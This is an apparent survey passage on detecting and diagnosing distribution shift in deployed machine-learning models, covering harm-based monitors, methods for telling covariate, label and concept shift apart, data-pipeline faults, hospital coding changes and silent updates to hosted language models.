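Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no other method matches CALD's balance between the two columns. The averages support this for TabICL, but the lead over monitoring the model's confidence comes entirely from one dataset, Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The confidence monitor always raised an alarm on that dataset, while CALD never did. On the other six harmless shifts, CALD raised no alarm 50% of the time, compared with 52% for the confidence monitor.

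CALD with TabICL raised an alarm on every batch from two shifts classed as harmless, Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. Accuracy on Bank Marketing fell by 4.4 points, which is below the 4.8-point cut-off for a harmful shift. That cut-off came from a statistical bound, not from a judgement about acceptable harm. An operator who tolerates a fall of only four points would want the Bank Marketing alarms.

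The researchers also used data known to have shifted, which a real operator would lack, to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average performance.

CALD's theoretical support is limited. The researchers prove that the anchor loss is lower on average after a sufficiently severe shift, provided the two training goals interfere little enough on the shifted data. They estimated the terms of this condition on ten benchmarks and found that it failed on all ten. When they measured the interference directly, it was weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten benchmarks, as their explanation of CALD predicts. This result supports the explanation but does not guarantee detection.

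Some false alarms are unavoidable because the anchor loss can respond to a change anywhere in the inputs, while accuracy changes only if more or fewer cases fall where the model makes mistakes.

### Harm that an average hides

An overall error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose attacks on one ethnic group make up 2% of the comments on a website, and a moderation model misses a fifth of those attacks. If the attackers adopt code words and the model starts missing all of them, its overall error rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points.

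*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors a moderation model in five ways. It tracks the overall wording of comments, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity the model predicts, and the share of comments that are toxic but that the model misses. An alarm from any monitor triggers an update.

The distance between the wording of the training data and that of later comments was 0.08, well below the alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking an identity group rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points, both above their thresholds of 0.5.

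In a second test, on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, the share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 percentage points. The wording monitor still raised no alarm, but it measured a distance of 0.28, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught the shift.

The comparison favours the harm monitors because they had more information. The monitor for missed comments used the true labels, and the one for identity attacks used human annotations. Xin and colleagues suggest that delayed reviews or weaker signals could replace these in live use, but they tested the system only on stored data.

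After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the model with 800 recent comments, mostly ones the model is likely to get wrong. This raised the share of toxic comments the model caught from 85% to 88% in the first test and from 71% to 85% in the second. Updating with a random sample of equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments left the share at 85% in the first test and raised it to 82% in the second.

The figures for the random sample are doubtful, however. In both tests, the targeted update reportedly caught a larger share of the toxic comments than the random update but also missed more of them, which is impossible if both were tested on the same comments.

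### Can harm detection replace type identification?

An operator with representative labels can establish that a shift is harmful without knowing its type. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method signals when to consider retraining, and it works for mixed shifts that fit no single type. But the method detects harm only after it has occurred. A lender whose labels take years to arrive may have made thousands of bad loans before the method raises an alarm.

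Without labels, judging whether a shift is harmful depends on knowing its type. The share of the clinic's patients with the finding rose to 78%. This rise is harmless if it is a label shift or a covariate shift, but harmful if a second illness caused it. Any method that classifies the shift as harmful or harmless without labels must rely on an assumption that rules out some of these explanations.

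| Label-free method | What it assumes about the shift |
|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of wrong predictions still equals the share below the old confidence threshold |
| Detectron | The shift is a covariate shift |
| D3M | The correct label for each input has not changed |
| CALD | The shift is neither a pure label shift nor a concept shift |

All four methods are therefore a poor fit for fraud, where P(Y|X) often changes.

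## Can the type of a shift be identified?

To tell a covariate shift from a label shift, an operator has to find out whether P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) stayed the same. The operator can check each part of the joint distribution directly if some of the new cases have labels, but otherwise the answer depends on assumptions.

### Testing each part of the distribution

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* presents **DetectShift**, a method that compares labelled cases from before and after a suspected shift. It runs five tests, for changes in P(X,Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). It measures the size of each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the old and new distributions are identical. For data in categories,

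KL = Σ (new probability) × ln(new probability / old probability)

For P(Y|X), the method averages this quantity over the new inputs, and for P(X|Y) it averages over the new classes. The divergences then add up in two ways, which match the two factorisations of the joint distribution:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

KL(X,Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

In the clinic, the share of patients with the finding rose from 60% to 78%. There were three possible explanations, and the table gives the divergences for each, rounded to three decimal places.

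| | P(X,Y) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.193 | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.193 | **0** |
| Covariate shift | 0.073 | 0.073 | **0** | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Second illness | 0.137 | 0.073 | 0.064 | **0** | 0.137 |

The change in P(X) is the same in every row, so only the columns that need labels can separate the explanations.

With images or wide tables, nobody can count how often each input occurs, so DetectShift trains a domain classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of being new, that case is about four times as probable under the new distribution as under the old. The average logarithm of this ratio over the new cases estimates the divergence. To estimate the divergence for P(Y|X), the method trains one classifier on inputs and labels and another on inputs alone,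 then subtracts the inputs-only estimate from the other.

To check whether chance could explain a divergence, the method recomputes it many times on altered data. For P(X,Y), P(X) and P(Y), it shuffles the tags that mark cases as old or new. For P(X|Y), it shuffles them only among cases with the same label. Few cases share the same input, so the equivalent shuffle for P(Y|X) is rarely possible. Instead, the method trains a model to predict labels from inputs and replaces the labels of the new cases with random draws from that model. The false alarm rate of this test is only approximately correct, and small errors in the model can add up over a large batch.

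The researchers applied DetectShift to credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, using 20,000 records a month. The label was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The inputs drifted from the beginning. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a larger share of the total shift. The researchers suspect that banks' relief measures caused this, but the tests cannot confirm a cause.

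In another experiment, digits from a second collection, USPS, were gradually mixed into the MNIST digits. The tests detected changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but not in P(Y) or P(Y|X), which is the pattern of a covariate shift. Correcting a classifier for covariate shift then improved its predictions.

That diagnosis relied on a test that found no change in P(Y|X), but a test can also miss a real change when it has too little data. Suppose the clinic has 100 labelled patients from each period and the shift is a covariate shift. A test at the 5% level would miss the change in P(X|Y) about half the time. In those cases the clinic would have no evidence of a change in either P(X|Y) or P(Y|X), and could not tell a covariate shift from a label shift.

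### Asking whether labels help to date a case

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) tests whether P(Y|X) has changed by comparing two domain classifiers, which try to tell old cases from new. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the labels. If the labels make it easier to tell the cases apart, P(Y|X) has changed. With the second illness, for example, patients with the finding are more often healthy than before, so a healthy patient with the finding probably came after the change.

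Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, some synthetic and some drawn from two public datasets. This measure and a nearest-neighbour version of it separated concept shifts from covariate shifts perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The other eight scored between 0 and 0.90. Several of those, which train a model on one dataset and test it on the other, scored about 0.8. A model tends to do worse on unfamiliar inputs even if the correct answers have not changed, so these measures can mistake a covariate shift for a concept shift. The nearest-neighbour version became unreliable when Oda added irrelevant features to bring the total to 64, whereas the classifiers still worked with 128 or more.

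*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) applied the same idea to fraud data. Adding the fraud labels did not help a classifier tell the training period from later periods, and the fraud model's performance had not dropped significantly. The researchers took this as evidence that there was no concept shift. But fraud is usually rare, so even a large change in how it occurs might affect too few cases for the classifier to learn from.

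Labels cannot reveal the type of a shift if the old and new inputs barely overlap. A hospital that switches from treating only adults to treating only children has no earlier patients of the same age to compare with the new ones. Oda proves that the more easily the inputs alone separate old cases from new, the less the labels can add. A monitor built on this measure therefore has a third possible verdict, "incomparable", for inputs that have shifted too far.

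In simulated streams of 20,000 cases, Oda found that this monitor identified the type of every shift correctly and raised no false alarms in 40 runs. It needed between 500 and 1,650 cases to detect a shift. When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 cases late, it detected concept shifts exactly that much later, but it detected covariate shifts just as quickly. For borderline shifts, however, repeated testing led to a verdict in only 63% of runs, and the verdicts were split almost evenly between the two possible actions.

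Oda also ran the monitor on INSECTS, a benchmark stream with five documented changes. All five were mixed, changing both P(X) and P(Y|X), so an operator who had to choose a single type for each would have been partly wrong.

### Dividing up a loss of performance

A shift can change both P(X) and P(Y|X) while only one of the changes does much harm. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes DISDE, a method to measure how much each change contributes to a rise in loss.

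Let R_old(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old P(Y|X), and R_new(x) its expected loss under the new one. These can be compared only on inputs that occur in both periods, so the method constructs a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both. The total rise in loss, E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old], is the sum of three terms:

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
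|---|---|---|
| Harder known inputs | E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old] | Difficult inputs that the model already knew have become more common |
| Changed P(Y given X) | E_S[R_new − R_old] | The same inputs now have different labels |
| Unfamiliar inputs | E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before |

In the clinic, the second illness raises the error from 20% to 38%. Harder known inputs account for 1.3 of the 18 percentage points, the changed P(Y|X) for 15.2, and unfamiliar inputs for 1.5. Under the covariate shift, the P(Y|X) term is zero.

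To estimate the terms, DISDE trains a domain classifier on the inputs and gives the most weight to cases the classifier cannot confidently place in either period. The method needs some labels from the new distribution, but fewer than training a new model would require. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how one defines the shared distribution.

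"Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift" tested DISDE on shifts constructed from census data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Its inputs left out people's education, which affects employment and differs between the states. DISDE correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to a change in P(Y|X). Adding education to the inputs raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

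They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, more of the drop came from familiar but harder inputs, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

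Label shift also changes P(Y|X), so a large middle term does not prove a concept shift in the sense of a new relation between inputs and labels. If the clinic's shift is a label shift, the error falls by six points, and DISDE attributes about five of them to the changed P(Y|X). Cai and colleagues point out that the method can measure the effect of label shift directly by using Y in place of X, but the operator has to think of doing so.

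### Naming the type without labels

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for medical images that needs no labels for the new data. It distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two:

1. **Detect.** Compare the diagnostic model's outputs on the reference and new images with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, and compare image features with maximum mean discrepancy. Stop if neither comparison finds a significant difference.
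2. **Estimate the new prevalence.** Find the class frequencies that would best explain the model's new outputs if nothing else had changed.
3. **Resample.** Draw reference images so that their class frequencies match this estimate.
4. **Compare the features again.** If they no longer differ, call the shift a prevalence shift.
5. **Compare the outputs again.** If the features still differ, there is a covariate shift. If the outputs differed at first but now match, call the shift mixed. Otherwise, call it a covariate shift alone.

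The resampling relies on P(X|Y) staying the same, as in the standard definition of label shift.

The method uses two kinds of comparison because each misses shifts that the other detects. Tests on the outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. Such a change alters the images but hardly affects the pneumonia predictions. Tests on features from self-supervised encoders, networks that learn from images without labels, detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. But the feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, even with 1,000 images.

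The researchers simulated shifts by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and repeated each test 200 times. With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 images, it identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of covariate shifts caused by a change of scanner or site. Results for mixed shifts varied between datasets. The method identified every mixture of a site change and a prevalence shift in the retinal photographs, but only 77% in one set of chest X-rays.

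These results differ from the clinic example, in which unlabelled data could not identify the type, because an image contains far more information than a single finding. In the clinic, the method would estimate a prevalence of 80% and resample the old patients accordingly. Exactly 78% of the resampled patients would then have the finding, as in the new data. The method would therefore classify the shift as a prevalence shift whichever of the three explanations was true. In an X-ray, a new scanner may also change the contrast or the noise, which a change in prevalence could not reproduce.

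The method therefore depends on covariate shifts leaving such traces. It can also go wrong in step 5, which estimates the prevalence as whatever value best accounts for the new outputs. If a new scanner makes the model predict disease more often, resampling may remove the difference in outputs. The method would then report a mixed shift even though the prevalence had not changed.

Concept shift is not one of the method's possible answers. If radiologists started to diagnose pneumonia from fainter signs, the images would stay the same, so the method would report no shift. If a new disease produced similar shadows, the method would have to classify the shift as a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or a mixture. The experiments could not reveal this problem, because resampling existing images does not change their labels.

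### Pairing monitors on a stream

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two conformal martingales in parallel on cases that arrive one at a time. Each martingale accumulates evidence of a change. One monitors only the inputs, while the other needs labels because it monitors the model's errors.

When the input monitor detects a change, the error monitor begins to adjust for it by applying importance weighting to earlier errors and comparing each new error with them. If only P(X) has changed, the new errors should look normal in this comparison. If the weighted monitor still raises an alarm, either P(Y|X) has changed or the inputs have moved too far for the weighting to work.

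| Input monitor | Weighted error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, for which the weighting compensates |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The researchers illustrate these patterns with a simulated model that predicts the risk of sepsis from one input, interpreted as a patient's age. An increase in young adult patients causes a mild covariate shift, and patients much older than any in the training data cause an extreme one. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children causes a concept shift.

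The rule fails if a concept shift also changes the inputs. The clinic's second illness and its label shift both change P(X) and P(Y|X), so either would eventually set off both monitors. Under the table, each would count as an extreme covariate shift, although every kind of patient in the new data also occurs in the old.

Prinster and colleagues' main experiments measured alarms and detection delays, not how accurately the monitor diagnosed the type of shift. On mildly corrupted images, the weighted monitor raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as an unweighted one. On three tabular datasets, it detected concept shifts after an average of 121 to 183 cases, compared with 514 to 985 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts.

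Oda reimplemented the method and tested its diagnosis. The method identified the type correctly whenever it detected a shift, and it detected strong concept shifts within about 50 cases, much sooner than Oda's own monitor. But it missed three of five weaker concept shifts and raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a few simulated streams and Oda's version of the software.

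### Letting the earliest alarm decide

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) diagnoses shifts in robots by attaching a separate monitor to each part of the system that might reveal a particular problem. The main test is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along the centre of a runway. One monitor checks the camera images for sensor faults. Another tracks the estimates of the aircraft's position and heading, which should change when the aircraft moves to a new airport.

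Each monitor trains a small neural network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time. Each correct guess multiplies the monitor's capital by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses. This threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The first monitor to raise an alarm determines the diagnosis.

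In 100 trials, the image monitor detected added noise after an average of 15 samples, and the position monitor detected a new airport after 22. Two conformal martingales took 38 and 63 samples. The researchers then added a third monitor for changes in brightness and measured how often the right monitor raised the first alarm.

| Actual shift | Image monitor | Position monitor | Brightness monitor | Right monitor earliest |
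|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 15.5 samples | 26.2 samples | no alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 samples | 16.4 samples | no alarm | 100% |
| Change in brightness | 23.0 samples | 28.8 samples | 17.7 samples | 89% |

The image and position monitors eventually responded to every shift, so the diagnosis depended on which responded first, sometimes by as few as five samples. An operator who checked the system later would find several alarms and would need to know their order.

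Hindy and colleagues also measured what a correct diagnosis was worth. Before any shift, the mean squared error of the position estimates was 0.17.

| Actual shift | No response | Generic retraining | Wrong remedy | Right remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right remedy for sensor noise was replacing the sensor, and the right remedy for a new airport was retraining with extra weight on recent data. The wrong remedy was the one meant for the other shift. In this experiment, the right remedy was clearly better than generic retraining. The wrong remedy did less well than the right one, but no worse than no response, and for sensor noise it also beat generic retraining.

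The diagnoses are closer to causes than to the standard types of shift, and the researchers acknowledge in an appendix that their shifts do not fit neatly into those mathematical categories. They could design a suitable monitor for each problem because they knew which problems they would introduce. For the brightness monitor, they even searched a neural network for the layer that responded most to brightness.

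A martingale can also test for a mathematical type of shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) constructs martingales that split into two parts, one for label shift and one for concept shift, which it defines as a change in P(X|Y), such as a disease that starts to cause different symptoms. By that definition, the clinic's covariate shift would also count as a concept shift, because it changes P(X|Y).

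### What the direction of cause can justify

When data cannot identify the type of shift, knowledge of causes can make one type more plausible than another. The clinic's rule is to assume label shift when the model predicts from a symptom and covariate shift when it predicts from a cause. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives the principle behind this rule, which is that the distribution of a cause tends to be independent of the mechanism that produces the effect. If more people in a town take up smoking, for example, the effect of smoking on the lungs stays the same.

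Smoking causes lung disease, so if a model predicts the disease from smoking, P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same. A disease causes its symptoms, so if a model predicts the disease from them, P(Y) can change while P(X|Y) stays the same. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explores what the direction of causation means for machine learning, and *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) derives the label-shift assumption from the case in which the label causes the input.

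The causal direction between input and label is not always obvious from the subject. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it by how people collected the data. For example, if the label on a chest X-ray comes from a laboratory test for pneumonia, the disease came before the image, but if a radiologist assigned the label by looking at the image, the image came before the label. Radiologists assigned labels from the images in one of the datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues used, although pneumonia is a textbook example of a disease that causes its symptoms.

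The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift matters less if the input fully determines the label, because a change in class frequencies can then satisfy both assumptions. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends label-shift methods in that case, since a few class frequencies are easier to work with than thousands of pixels.

The rule can also fail because of how cases reach the model. Suppose the finding is a symptom, and doctors start referring more patients to the clinic because of it. P(X|Y) changes, since a larger share of the clinic's sick patients now have the symptom. If the doctors consider nothing else, P(Y|X) stays the same, so this is a covariate shift even though the label causes the input.

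Causal knowledge supports an assumption about the type of shift, but the assumption is still needed. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a broader assumption that covers both covariate and label shift, which may suit an operator who is unsure of the causal direction.

### Which features or groups moved

An operator may also want to know which features or groups of people changed. The usual first step is to compare averages, but different shifts can change an average by the same amount. If patients are on average five years older than before, everyone may be five years older, or a fifth of them may be 25 years older.

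*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) explains a shift as a set of movements that would turn the old data into the new. Many sets of movements would do this, so the method looks for one that moves the data as little as possible and is simple enough to understand. One version changes only a few features, while another divides the data into groups and moves every point in a group by the same amount. A score measures how much of the shift the explanation covers, and the operator can allow more features or groups if the score is too low.

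The group version was tested on American census data, with men as the old population and women as the new one. On average, the chance of earning over $50,000 differed by about 20 percentage points. The explanation with four groups showed a much larger gap among middle-aged people with bachelor's degrees, where the share earning that much fell from nearly 100% of men to 38% of women.

The other version compared online comments about women with comments about men. A list of average differences was almost 30,000 words long. Adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman" accounted for 11% of the difference.

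Kulinski and Inouye warn that such explanations may show only correlations. The result also depends on the choice of distance measure, for example on how many years of age count as much as one year of education. Because the method treats inputs and labels alike, it does not identify the type of shift. An earlier method they describe attributes a shift to particular causal mechanisms, but the operator has to supply the correct causal graph.

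Splitting the data by outcome gives more direct evidence of the shift's type. *dashi* (2026), a software library for studying shifts over time and between sources, can display the inputs separately for each outcome, which again requires labels. One intended use is to notice when hospitals adopt a new definition of sepsis, which changes the measurements typical of patients with that label.

### Why choosing a detector presupposes a type

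An operator has to choose a detector before knowing what kind of shift will occur, and relying on only one limits which kinds can be found. In Oda's simulations, a domain classifier given only inputs detected covariate shifts after 1,000 cases but missed every concept shift. In Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, tests on the model's outputs were good at finding changes in prevalence but nearly useless for changes in the share of women.

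The methods that name a type also choose from a fixed list, and may assign one of the listed types even when none fits. In most of the experiments, the researchers created the shifts themselves, using only types that their method could name. High accuracy in such a test shows that the method can tell those types apart, but not how often a shift in a working hospital will belong to one of them.

Combining detectors reduces the risk of missing a shift. With 1,000 images, Roschewitz and colleagues' combination of output and feature tests detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift they simulated. But both tests use only the images, so neither can detect a change in how doctors diagnose the disease.

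## Did the world change, or the data pipeline, or the model?

Suppose a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will cancel, and one week recorded listening drops sharply. People may be listening less, or the software that matches listening events to subscribers may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros. Both can produce the same numbers in the activity column, but only the second calls for a software repair.

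A holiday, a price rise or a programming error could each produce a covariate shift, so knowing the type of shift is not enough to identify its cause.

### True values and recorded values

Leest and colleagues use the streaming service to distinguish two processes. One generates the true features X and outcomes Y, such as how much people listen and whether they cancel. The other, the data pipeline, turns X into the recorded features X\*, which are all the model receives. The pipeline is a chain of tables, calculations and joins, which combine two tables by matching an identifier such as a subscriber number. If the identifiers stop matching, the pipeline finds no listening events for some subscribers and records their activity as zero.

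Suppose 20 of every 100 subscribers have stopped listening, and 12 of those 20 will cancel. Of the 80 who still listen, 4 will cancel. The model predicts a cancellation whenever the recorded activity is zero. The table shows what happens if the share of zeros rises to 60%, either because people stop listening or because the join fails for half of all subscribers. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model, combines the share of predicted cancellations that are right with the share of actual cancellations that the model predicts.

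| | Recorded activity is zero | Subscribers who cancel | Cancel, among those with a recorded zero | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 16% | 60% | 0.67 |
| People stop listening | 60% | 38% | 60% | 0.73 |
| The join fails | 60% | 16% | 23% | 0.37 |

The failed join looks like a concept shift. Among subscribers with a recorded zero, the share who cancel falls from 60% to 23%, so P(Y|X\*) has changed. The relation between true listening and cancelling, P(Y|X), has not changed. A test for concept shift would correctly raise an alarm, but an operator would be wrong to conclude that customers had changed. A model retrained on these data would learn that a recorded zero is only weak evidence of cancelling, which would stop being true as soon as someone repaired the join.

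### Estimating performance on the wrong assumption

It takes the service several weeks to learn who has cancelled, so it must estimate the model's performance until then. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. It triples the weight of the old subscribers with zero activity and halves the weight of the others. The estimated F1 score is 0.73 whichever explanation is true.

**Optimal transport** moves the old data points to match the new ones in the way that changes them least overall, and each point keeps its old label. That is the right assumption for a pipeline fault, which changes people's records but not their behavior. In the example, 40 active subscribers are moved to zero, and their two cancellations move with them. The estimate is therefore 0.37, again whichever explanation is true.

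Leest and colleagues tested both estimators on public data from a streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated F1 score over 30 random draws.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
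|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | **0.01** | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.05** |
| Both | **0.06** | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well when its assumption held and did worse than ignoring the shift when it didn't. Importance weighting's average error never exceeded 0.16, while optimal transport's reached 0.41. On this dataset, an operator who didn't know the cause of the shift would have risked a smaller error with importance weighting.

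### What the pipeline's own records reveal

A record of what the pipeline did to each row can show whether a listener has left or their events went missing, which statistics on the finished features cannot show. Leest and colleagues list six common faults and a record that would expose each one.

| Fault | Record that exposes it | Why the features alone may not |
|---|---|---|
| A field goes missing | Count of missing values before the pipeline fills them in | The filled-in values look ordinary |
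| A join fails | Flag showing whether each row found a match | A false zero looks like a true one |
| A table is not refreshed | Age of the stored copy | Last week's values are all plausible |
| Events arrive late | Delay between the latest processed event and the prediction | Activity merely looks low |
| A conversion changes | Source values stored beside the results | Customers may really have changed how they pay |
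| Part of the code is updated | Version number stored with each row | Old and new results are mixed together |

**Data lineage** is a record of the source tables and operations that produced each feature. An engineer can use it to trace an unexpected change in a feature back to the table or operation that caused it.

These records also allow better estimates. Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault on labelled reference data, for example by failing the same share of joins there. They then apply importance weighting, using only the columns the fault did not affect, and score the model's predictions against the known labels. The weighting cannot account for shifts that appear only in the affected columns. If the activity column is unusable, weighting by age and country will capture a younger audience but not a drop in listening among people of the same age and country.

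Their main experiments used 12 benchmark datasets and three that run over time, on subscription cancellations, taxi journeys and loan defaults. All had some natural change in population, to which the researchers added simulated faults. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score when values went missing. (The taxi model predicts a duration, so it has no F1 score.)

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Fault and population together |
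|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmark datasets | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.122 | **0.026** |
| Cancellations | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.157 | **0.068** |
| Loan defaults | **0.029** | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error for most datasets, faults and performance measures, with a few exceptions such as the loan defaults here.

The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would improve the model's score by comparing the score with and without one of the faults. In a simulated 12-week deployment with five faults, one join failed for a large share of subscribers in week 6, yet repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a table of payment methods would have helped most that week, as the procedure correctly estimated. By week 12, the activity data were badly out of date, but refreshing them would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more cancellations.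 The estimates did not predict a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The injected faults had not caused this fall, which coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate.

These results depend on the engineer having already identified the faults. When four faults occurred at once, the errors shrank as more of the faults were specified. The researchers did not test the method with a wrongly identified fault or on a real incident.

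### How engineers investigate an alert

In practice, much of the necessary information is missing or scattered. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who run models at banks, online shops and technology companies. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. Most teams monitored the distribution of the model's predictions, which responds to problems anywhere upstream but doesn't show where they are.

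Teams in only two sessions had lineage graphs. One team noticed a drop in its sample size, followed the graph through each filter and soon found the one responsible. A team without a graph described "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened". Someone had changed a setting where the source data entered the system, and the change had passed through several stages before it appeared as a rise in false positives. At another company, a faulty filter discarded a quarter of the data before anyone noticed, which an engineer thought took a few months.

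Often the evidence exists but nobody connects it to the alert. One team stored every version of its configuration but had no tool to show that a sudden distribution shift had followed a configuration change. Another team found an empty feature only because the number of predictions per second had dropped.

As a rule of thumb, one team of engineers took a shift seriously only when two signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. The team also split its data by customer group. A public holiday would probably affect one country, and a sales campaign mainly new customers, but in one incident every group changed, in different ways. This suggested an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in a system the model depended on.

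To learn about events outside the company, participants mostly asked people. Business analysts knew about marketing campaigns and supply problems that no database recorded. Participants learned of some faults through what they called an angry phone call. None of them used the causal graphs that researchers have proposed for attributing shifts. Leest and colleagues did not check participants' accounts against dashboards or incident tickets, so the study may have missed habits that nobody thought to mention.

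An earlier interview study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), also found that engineers relied on improvisation. One engineer "sort of poked around" until they found the answer. Others compared groups of customers or data points to see where the model was failing. The bugs varied, and included column headings that moved within a table and a corrupted value used to fill in missing data. Many of them made the model perform much worse in production than in testing, starting on the first day.

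The interviewees worried more about missing or corrupted data than about gradual changes in the world, which they said frequent retraining handled. Their alerts did not make the two easy to tell apart. One engineer ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Naveed and colleagues still list separating real shifts from seasonality, batch effects and noise as an open problem in monitoring.

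### When a hospital changes its codes

The way data is recorded can also change without anyone making a mistake. Hospitals describe diagnoses and procedures with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. In 2015, American hospitals replaced its ninth revision, ICD-9, with ICD-10, which raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) examined 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, a period in which the hospital switched to a new set of medical codes. To make the years comparable, the study grouped both sets of codes into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The data still showed a break at the switch. For example, the chapter for cardiovascular procedures became less common and the one for imaging became more common. The share of admissions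 that ended in death stayed stable at about 3%.

The study also trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on every other year. The models generally did best on years from the same coding era. A model trained on ICD-9 records therefore lost accuracy on ICD-10 records, even though both sets of records used the common chapters.

Fernández-Narro classifies the change as both a covariate shift and a genuine concept shift, because the relation between some chapters and death had changed. However, the relation that changed was between recorded codes and death. Moving a procedure from one chapter to another would alter the death rate in both, even if every illness stayed as dangerous as before. Treatment may also have changed over those 12 years, and it is impossible to tell from the codes alone how much recoding and treatment each contributed.

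The timing is also uncertain because the database conceals exact admission dates. The study had to assign each admission to an approximate year, which could be off by one. This put the apparent break at 2014, a year early, and may have made it look sharper than it was. The main conclusions held when the study used the database's original three-year periods. An operator with access to the hospital's own records could date the change directly from a field giving the version of each code.

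### When the provider changes the model

Many companies use a language model hosted by another company. They send each prompt to an endpoint, an address that returns the model's answer, and the provider can change the model behind it. When that happens, the customer's inputs and the correct answers may stay the same. In that case P(X,Y) has not changed, so there is no distribution shift, but the expected loss can still rise because a different f is making the predictions.

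A monitor on the inputs will not respond to a change in the model. A monitor on the outputs may, but its alarm is easy to misread. Black-box shift detection uses a jump in pneumonia predictions as evidence that the X-rays have changed, but this inference is sound only if the model has stayed the same.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed what nine providers disclose about changes to their deployed models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version. A general name can point to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while it upgraded the model behind it, according to its changelog. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluations.

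The model's behaviour can change even if its weights, the numbers learned in training, do not. A provider may edit the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, add a safety filter, or reduce the numerical precision to save money. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model. Behaviour can also change by accident, as it did in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected the bugs. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

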